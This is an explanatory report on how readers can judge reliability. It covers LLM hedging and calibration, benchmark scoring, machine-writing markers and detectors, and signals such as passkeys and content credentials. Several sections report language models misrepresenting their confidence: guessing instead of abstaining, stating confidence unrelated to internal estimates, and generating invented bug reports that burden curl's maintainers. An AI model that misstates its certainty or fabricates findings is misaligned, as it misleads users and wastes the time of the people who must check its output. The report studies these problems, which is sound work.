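Overall, 44% of the answers were wrong, with an error rate of 64% for hedged answers and 40% for unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one gave almost no reassurance, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges were less informative on the incomplete questions, where the models had to guess what the question was about. Only 6% of the answers there mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

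These figures may understate what the models can do. The researchers asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and used the lowest available reasoning settings. The two raters also agreed poorly at first on what counted as a hedge, but agreed perfectly after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

The choice of hedge seems to matter less than whether there is one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by repeating the question several times and counting the new answers that did not contradict it. Average confidence differed little between hedges, and the confidence behind a given hedge varied across the sets of questions.

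Most models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across subjects, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 without that option. A reader should therefore not read much into the difference between a chatbot's "probably" and its "possibly". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports one set of estimates for GPT-4o, an older model, in which "I think" went with a higher probability (71%) than "I'm confident" (65%).

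### Asking for a number

Users can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When they had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, while their true chance of being right was below 10%.

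Some newer models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each answer. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

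Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating their actual confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would score if it were certain of every answer and wrong 37% of the time.

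The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model could do well just by knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was clearly better, so its probabilities helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But users see these probabilities only if they ask for them, and these results don't show how well the same models hedge in ordinary conversation.

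### How readers respond

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

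One score measures how well the models' internal confidence and the readers' ratings each separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' ratings scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence contained a good deal of information about their mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

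On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right much more often than they were. This may have been a reasonable mistake, because the researchers had chosen questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence. As a result, the models got only 50–63% of them right, probably fewer than people would expect from everyday use. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

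In a second set of experiments, the models had to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. Readers' confidence rose and fell with these words. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the model seemed unsure, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model was.

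The wording of a hedge also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

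More detailed warnings aren't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect its errors. A coarser display, which marked the uncertainty of relations, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

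### Why tests discourage "I don't know"

If honest doubt is useful to readers, it is puzzling that models express so little of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, so a student with even a 5% chance of being right should guess. Most tests of language models use the same scoring, and developers choose and adjust their models partly by the results.

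The usual remedy in exams is to deduct points for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence $t$, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for a blank, exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A student who is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points and should leave the question blank.

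Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how much the scoring rule matters in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 difficult factual questions. The last column adds the score each model would have received with a 3-point penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
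| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −210 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −46 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored slightly higher (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

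Telling language models how they will be scored doesn't fully stop them from guessing too often. Researchers told four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, that leaving a question unanswered would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentive as giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. All four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

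Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer with factual errors. This shows that the benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the models' behaviour results from that reward.

The argument also explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges. A test that checks only the final answer will usually accept both "I think it's Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so hedging doesn't lower a model's score. The pressure against "I think" probably comes more from raters, who prefer assertive answers, and from reward models trained on their preferences. On Fein and colleagues' mathematics problems, reward models usually scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one.

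### When every answer carries a warning

Developers could overcorrect by rewarding hedges whether or not the answer is doubtful. A model trained this way might hedge everything, like Model A in the earlier example, and its hedges wouldn't help readers identify the doubtful answers. The notice that accompanies ChatGPT's answers, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", has the same problem. It may remind new users that errors happen, but it applies equally to every answer, so it can't show them which ones to check.

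Models that stay silent whenever they are in doubt also withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as in many published studies (0.71 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They argue that models should instead hedge doubtful answers, which preserves the right ones and makes the wrong ones less harmful.

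### Matching words to internal confidence

Such hedges are useful only if they reflect the model's confidence in each particular answer. Yona and colleagues propose that a model should sound sure when it would give the same answer if asked again, and unsure when it might well contradict itself. In the studies they review, internal measures of confidence typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones. The unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' experiment scored 0.56. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but it suggests that models could hedge much more informatively than they do.

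*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but that this estimate is nearly unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made the models better calibrated.

Percentages may be easier for models to get right than words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), researchers trained a small model to express its internal confidence in different ways. Out of 932 answers, its stated confidence poorly matched its internal confidence in 8 when it gave a percentage, 50 when it worked a hedge into the sentence, and 196 when it added the hedge at the end. Without such training, percentages can be useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models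 asked for a percentage state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Asking one of the better current models for a probability is probably more informative than interpreting its hedges. Asking the same question in several new conversations is a crude way to measure the model's internal confidence, since answers that contradict one another can't all be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time and report high confidence in it. In that case, even hedges that accurately matched its internal confidence would give no warning.

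## Are the marks of machine writing a better cue?

As misspellings became less informative, many readers began to distrust text that looks machine-made. They watch for overused words such as "delve", frequent em dashes, stock sentence patterns such as "it's not just a tool, it's a partner", and an unvarying tone. They infer from the style that a language model wrote the text, and then infer from its origin that it is poor or dishonest. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. Some people naturally write like a chatbot, and an honest researcher may have a model tidy up a sound paper.

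Sometimes machine authorship is itself the offence. In May 2026, people accused the author of a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many people mocked the literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, for simply asking Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation didn't stand, and the story won the overall prize. Only authorship matters in such a dispute, but a reader who wants to know whether a study is sound needs the marks to indicate machine authorship and machine authorship to indicate poor work.

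### Favourite words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues searched 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 for machine vocabulary. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would use it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many as predicted, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. The words that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic, whereas those that surged during the pandemic were mostly about the pandemic itself, such as "lockdown". They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

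If the prediction for "delves" was right, 27 of every 28 abstracts that used the word would not have used it without language models. The word was therefore strong evidence in 2024 that a model had written or edited part of an abstract, though some authors may have picked it up from other people's writing.

More ordinary words reveal little about a single text but are useful for estimating how common machine assistance is. Let $p$ be the share of human-written abstracts that contain a word, $q$ the share of all abstracts that contain it, and $\beta$ the share that a model helped to write. Even if every assisted abstract contained the word, $q$ could be no more than $(1-\beta)p + \beta$, so

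$$\beta \geq \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025, half of biomedical abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33% without LLMs, which implies that at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, were LLM-assisted. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* raises the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by looking for any of a large set of words. But "these" is almost useless for judging one abstract, because two-thirds of the abstracts containing it would have contained it anyway.

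Finding several marker words in one text is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59.3% of the biomedical papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore". Multiplying the two words' likelihood ratios would therefore overstate the evidence, as with the words in the Prosper loan requests.

Marker words may also expose some users more than others. Kobak and colleagues' minimum estimates of model use were about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in use, but the team suggests that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words in a model's output. If so, a reader who looks for these words will mostly catch second-language writers.

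### The em dash

The em dash may be a cue to machine writing because it takes a person more effort than a language model. Most keyboards have no key for it, so a person needs a shortcut or an autocorrect rule, while a model can produce one as easily as a comma. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined the discussion sections of 69,632 health-science preprints. About 4% contained an em dash before ChatGPT's release and throughout 2023. The share rose to 8% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. It hardly changed in routine sections such as the acknowledgments, which suggests that the rise wasn't just due to new typesetting software.

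In 2025, about 20% of preprints had an em dash. If 4% would have had one anyway, about four-fifths of the preprints with em dashes had them because of something new, probably a language model. But most biomedical papers by then showed signs of machine assistance, and 80% of preprints had no em dash, so a lack of em dashes gives very little reason to believe that a person wrote the text.

Em dashes are also easy to miscount. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that early em-dash counts depended on how old volumes were scanned. When the researchers counted all forms of the dash together, the total was fairly stable.

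The rate of em dash use varies greatly between models and between people. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had models write essays of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so one human writer used them at a higher rate than any of the models.

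### How the marks fade

In March and April 2024, several papers listed words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts almost immediately. "Significant", which had received less publicity and is too common to look suspicious, kept rising. The decline started in April, before the May release of GPT-4o that another team gave as its cause. Authors probably kept using language models but began deleting the best-known words.

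Developers have also changed the models. GPT-5.4 used 1.4 em dashes per thousand words in Freeburg's test, far fewer than GPT-4.1. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* reports OpenAI's November 2025 announcement that ChatGPT would now obey users' instructions to avoid em dashes.

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both described efforts to reduce jargon and awkward phrasing, and users of their newest models reported that the prose was clearer but some habits persisted. The review found few comparable measurements of these models, so it is unclear whether a list of telltale words from 2024 still applies.

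A mark can also become a weaker cue because people adopt it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* cites evidence that people have begun to use machine vocabulary in speech. Its authors think this happens more slowly than direct machine editing, but a word's likelihood ratio gets closer to 1 as more people adopt it.

Some marks of machine writing don't disappear quickly after they're publicized. In the first four months of 2026, 21% of the health-science preprints had an em dash in the discussion section, about the same as in 2025.

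### Readers who can tell, and readers who can't

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported experiments in which 4,600 people tried to recognise machine-written self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, and did little better than chance. Participants took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, and the researchers could use these beliefs to make machine text seem more human than human text.

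Practice seems to make people much better at spotting machine writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, had people judge English non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written. Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models scored close to chance but were very confident. They were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought that people write more grammatically than machines. Five people who often used language models for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, even though some of the machine-written ones had been reworded to escape detection.

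The experts relied on specific words and on patterns such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. They also noticed that people keep writing "says", while models more often use "notes" or "explains". These were skilled readers, and the models they were tested on, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, are now old. Individual experts were also less reliable than the group. One who took informality as a sign of a human writer caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those it had written to sound more human.

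That failure shows why somemight add typos on purpose. Teachers tend to take mistakes as evidence that a student wrote an essay, and a chatbot can add mistakes as easily as it can remove them. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) cites a 2026 article titled "Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI", which suggests that the pressure on writers is real. But there is little evidence of how often people add typos deliberately, or whether it works. If the practice became common, typos would stop being evidence of a human writer, for the same reason that clean text stopped being evidence of honesty.

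### How automatic detectors work

One family of detectors measures how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each word $w_i$ given the words before it, and the detector calculates the text's *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing. But people also write predictable text, and a famous passage can look machine-made because it appeared many times in the model's training data. This may explain an example in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), in which commercial detectors rated a Chinese preface from the year 675 as more than 50% machine-written.

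Other detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. They seem to recognise mainly the style that models acquire late in training, when developers teach them to give answers people like. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue the same human-written passages before and after this training. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the earlier versions' text and 98.5% of the later versions'.

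The simplest method is to ask a general language model whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The model can also give reasons, but these are less dependable than its verdict. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one model cited the detail and coherence of a passage on medical malpractice as evidence of a human writer, while another cited the same qualities as evidence of a machine.

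The table compares people with current software. The likelihood ratio is for a verdict of "machine-written".

| Who or what judged | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely write with language models (Russell and colleagues) | 52% | 43% | 1.1 |
| Frequent users, judging alone (Russell and colleagues) | 3% | 7% | 28 |
| Eight language models from 2026, on average (Yuan and colleagues) | 3.6% | 13.4% | 24 |
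| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | 1 of 9,687 | 3% | about 2,000 or more |
| Pangram 4.1 (Desai and colleagues) | 0 of 9,687 | 3% | about 3,000 or more |

The rows come from different tests, so they aren't a strict ranking. Yuan and colleagues used shorter texts, and their average covers eight detectors, some of them weak. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99.2% of the time. Desai and colleagues counted false alarms only on English texts they trusted to be human-written, and one member of the team works for Pangram's developer.

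Detectors have improved even as individual marks have faded, presumably because they can combine many small clues that nobody thinks to remove. Text by newer models is still harder to detect. The eight language models used as detectors missed 6–7% of text by older models but 13.4% of text by models from 2026.

Mixed authorship is a bigger problem. The strongest general models in Desai and colleagues' comparison detected only about 80% of the human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. But in the lightest edits from one collection, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words, and it isn't obvious that those texts count as machine-written.

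### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by machines. A detector with the average error rates of the eight language models would correctly flag 433 of the machine essays and wrongly flag 342 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 44% of the flagged essays would be human-written. A detector that caught 97% of the machine essays and wrongly flagged 0.03% of the human ones, roughly the highest rate consistent with Pangram's result, would flag 485 essays correctly and about 3 wrongly.

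A good detector can still produce many false accusations if a school treats uncertain results as evidence of AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays as AI, but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels and accepted lower-confidence results.

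The risk also grows with the number of essays. If false alarms were random, an honest student who handed in 40 essays would have a 77% chance of at least one at a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, but only about 1% at a rate of 0.03%. In practice, false alarms probably happen repeatedly to the same people, whose natural style resembles a model's. Fewer innocent students would then be accused, but a second flag would be much weaker confirmation than it appears.

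### Detectors and second-language writers

The best-known evidence of unfair detection is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. The likely reason is that the detectors look for predictable text, and second-language writers tend to use common, predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the false alarms fell to about 12%.

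Detectors can avoid bias against non-native speakers. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE exam and found no such bias. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to current tools, although a detector with a low average error rate can still make more errors for some groups than others.

Some free detectors still do badly on unfamiliar languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one widely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-written. It also tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text.

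A perfectly accurate detector would also flag second-language writers more often, because they use language models more. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* estimates that models helped with 72% of papers in 2025 from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking countries. Whether those flags are unfair depends on what readers infer from them.

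### Does machine authorship mean poor work?

People trust writing less when they learn that AI was involved. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. This was seemingly because they assumed that AI had done all the work without supervision. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

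Readers also seem to judge writers for using AI. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing about it. This gives writers a reason to hide harmless use, so voluntary labels may identify the more candid users rather than the less careful ones.

These experiments measure how much people rely on machine authorship as a cue, not whether the cue is valid. Submissions to *Organization Science* offer a rough test of its validity. The journal's figures imply that the detector scored the abstract as more than 70% machine-written for 14.7% of the papers that editors rejected without review and 5.8% of the others. A score that high therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for rejection without review, while a score of 15–30% had a ratio of only about 0.7. However, the editors could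 see the prose and may have rejected some papers because they disliked it.

The cue is even weaker when readers can't be sure whether a machine wrote the paper. Suppose that those two percentages are the true shares of machine-written papers, and that a detector has the average error rates of the eight language models. It would flag 15.8% of the rejected papers and 8.4% of the others, a ratio of 1.9. For a reader as inaccurate as the people who rarely write with language models, the ratio would be about 1.01, so we could learn practically nothing about a paper from that reader's suspicion.

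When nearly everyone uses AI writing tools, readers learn little about whether a paper is sound, even from knowing for certain that it was machine-assisted. If 89% of biomedical papers are assisted and 10% of all biomedical papers are unsound, then even if every unsound paper was assisted, only 11.2% of the assisted papers are unsound.

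## Which signals of identity, origin and effort are hard to fake?

Correct spelling, a tailored letter and a natural-sounding style are weak signals because the sender controls them and can now produce them with almost no effort. A better signal needs at least one of two properties. It can be a costly signal with an *unequal cost*, meaning that dishonest or careless senders find it harder to produce. Or it can allow an *independent check*, meaning that the receiver can confirm it through something the sender doesn't control.

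Even a signal with both properties can mislead a reader who expects too much of it. A verified sender can still send a false message, and someone who provably worked hard can still get the wrong answer.

### Passkeys

A fake login page works because people can type a password anywhere, so their safety depends on noticing that something is wrong. A passkey takes this decision away from them. It replaces the password with a pair of matching cryptographic keys, and works as follows:

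1. When a customer sets up a passkey with her bank, her phone creates the two keys. It gives the public key to the bank and keeps the private key, filed under the bank's web address.
2. Each time she logs in, the bank sends a new random number.
3. Her browser passes on the number together with the address of the site it is really connected to.
4. If the phone holds a key for that address, it asks for her fingerprint or PIN, then uses the private key to sign the number and the address.
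5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A phishing email might take a customer to a perfect copy of her bank's site, at an address that differs by one letter. Her phone has no key for that address, so it can't sign anything, however well the page is written or however tired she is. The fraudster can request a random number from the real bank and forward it to be signed, but her browser still gives the phone the fake address.

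A code sent by text message doesn't have this property. A customer who believes a fake page will type the code into it along with the password, and the fraudster can use both on the real site seconds later. Such codes still stop a thief who has only the password, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, recommends them as an extra login step.

Fraudsters can still get around a passkey. If the bank also accepts a password, or lets a caller reset the account by answering a few questions, they will try those routes. Malicious software on a customer's computer may be able to take over the session after login. A passkey protects only logins, so it doesn't stop a fake invoice that asks an accountant to pay into a new bank account.

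### Calling back

An accountant can stop a fake invoice by ignoring the phone number in the email and calling the supplier at the number in last year's contract. The fraudster may have copied the supplier's logo and style, and may even know about the order, but the call reaches the real supplier, who can confirm that it hasn't changed banks. The check is independent because the accountant had the number before the fraud began.

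The same method works against a suspicious phone call. A fraudster can fake both the displayed number and the voice, so it is safer to hang up and dial a known number. The FBI warns that criminals have used cloned voices to get into people's bank accounts. It also suggests listening closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, but these surface cues will presumably become less reliable as cloning improves.

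Calling the supplier back fails if the phone number comes from the fraudster, for example through a fake website that turns up in a search. It also fails if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's phone line or the supplier is dishonest. Probably the most common failure is that nobody calls. An accountant who calls only when an email looks odd is relying on surface cues again, so the rule has to cover every change of bank details.

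### What phishing training achieves

Many organisations try to teach staff to spot the cues instead. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months in 2023. Every employee received one simulated phishing email a month. In four randomly chosen groups, employees who clicked on the link saw a training page, with a different style of training for each group. In a fifth group, those who clicked saw only an error message.

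Across the ten emails, training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, from about 14% to about 12%. The choice of email affected the click rate far more, as these four show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
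| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training helped most with the email that hardly anyone fell for even without it. After one month, 10% of employees had clicked at least once, and after eight months 56% had, so a patient attacker would eventually have got most of the staff to click. All employees also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click.

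The 1.7 points measure the value of the training programme, not of reading the training material. Only people who clicked saw the training page, and more than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds. People who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on later emails, but they may just be more careful. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with about 14,000 employees, in which this kind of training had no benefit and may have done some harm.

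These results don't contradict the experiment in which people recognised 75% of phishing emails soon after a short course, because those participants had no other work to do.

The hospital trial didn't test passkeys, and it recorded clicks, not stolen passwords. Still, the way passkeys work implies a large advantage against emails that try to steal a login, because they would protect even the 31% who clicked on the vacation email. They wouldn't help against a link that installs malicious software, another kind of attack the emails imitated.

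### Signed content credentials

A photograph or document may pass between many people before it reaches a reader, so calling the person who forwarded it may not reveal where it came from. Content credentials attach a record of its origin to the file. The standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations.

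A camera or editing program that supports the standard records statements about the file, such as the time of creation, the device used and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs both with a private key. A certificate from a company that readers' software trusts links the key to a named signer. The reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate. If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

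A valid credential shows that somebody with the signing key attached these statements to exactly this file. This is an independent check of origin, because a forger posing as a newspaper doesn't have the newspaper's key. But a signed statement can still be false. A company can sign a report full of invented sales figures, and a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. Signing is about as easy for dishonest people as for honest ones, so a signature alone isn't evidence of honesty. Readers can mainly use it to learn whose reputation to consider.

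A missing credential is very weak evidence that something is fake. Suppose that 5% of genuine news photographs carry a newspaper's credential and no fakes do. The likelihood ratio in favour of a photograph without one being fake is then only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Many honest copies will also lack a credential, because taking a screenshot or copying a paragraph out of a signed document usually removes it.

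### Fees and deposits

When a reader can't check every submission, charging for each one can discourage careless senders, even though everyone pays the same. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each report of a real security flaw. A careful report takes $100 of work and has a 30% chance of earning the reward, while a careless one costs $1 to generate and has a 1% chance. If $F$ is the fee, the expected profits are

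$$\text{careful: } 0.30 \times 1000 - 100 - F \qquad \text{careless: } 0.01 \times 1000 - 1 - F$$

Without a fee, the careful researcher expects to gain $200 and the careless one $9, so both send reports. With a $20 fee, the careful researcher still expects to gain $180, but the careless one expects to lose $11. The careless researcher pays more in fees for each reward, about 100 fees compared with about three for the careful one. A deposit that the company returns for any honest attempt would cost careful researchers less when they turn out to be wrong.

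Fees work badly when a single success is very valuable. A fraudster with a 1% chance of stealing $10,000 would pay $20 per attempt. Fees also shut out people who can't afford them, much as spelling mistakes counted against poor borrowers.

Lowering the reward is a weaker remedy. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, cut its public payouts for security reports by at least half from 27 July 2026 (Krčmář, 2026, *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*). The reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–30,000 to $10,000. A careless report with a 1% chance of earning $10,000 would still be worth $100 on average, far more than it costs to generate, so the cut mostly reduces what careful researchers earn.

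### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data, found in phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers began paying for security reports in 2019. By the end, they had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, as Stenberg (2026), curl's founder, recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports had described a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the others were inventions by language models, and some took a long time to disprove.

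The maintainers first tried simpler defences. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, they added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI. The form relied on reporters' honesty, and after three or four people had declared AI use, the admissions stopped. The maintainers also banned offenders, but this had little force because offenders could open a new account the next day.

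They ended the rewards in January 2026. The table shows what happened to the reports.

| Period | Reward | Number of reports | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | – | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Far fewer | – |
| March–April 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The end of the rewards may not explain the recovery in quality. The maintainers also moved to a different reporting site in February and back in March, so the temporary drop may have had other causes. Language models were improving too. When Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, asked other projects whether they had seen the same trend towards more and better reports, people from more than two dozen said yes. Other programmes that paid rewards, such as those for Ruby and Node, escaped the 2025 surge, so money alone can't explain why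 curl suffered so much.

Rewards may still attract junk reports, however. By October 2026, Google had frozen its rewards for flaws in open-source software, and *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that big technology companies were complaining of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. Ending rewards probably helped curl somewhat, but better tools probably explain more of the improvement.

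As the reports sent to curl improved, its maintainers had more work. In 2025, at most 5 of every 100 reports described real vulnerabilities. By April 2026, curl was receiving about 200 reports in the time it had previously taken to receive 100. About 30 of them described real vulnerabilities, and more of the other 170 pointed to ordinary bugs. The maintainers stopped accepting reports for the whole of July to recover. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, offered one exception, which was that anyone who bought a support contract could have an emergency report read sooner. This amounted to a fee for attention, and *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that nobody new paid it.

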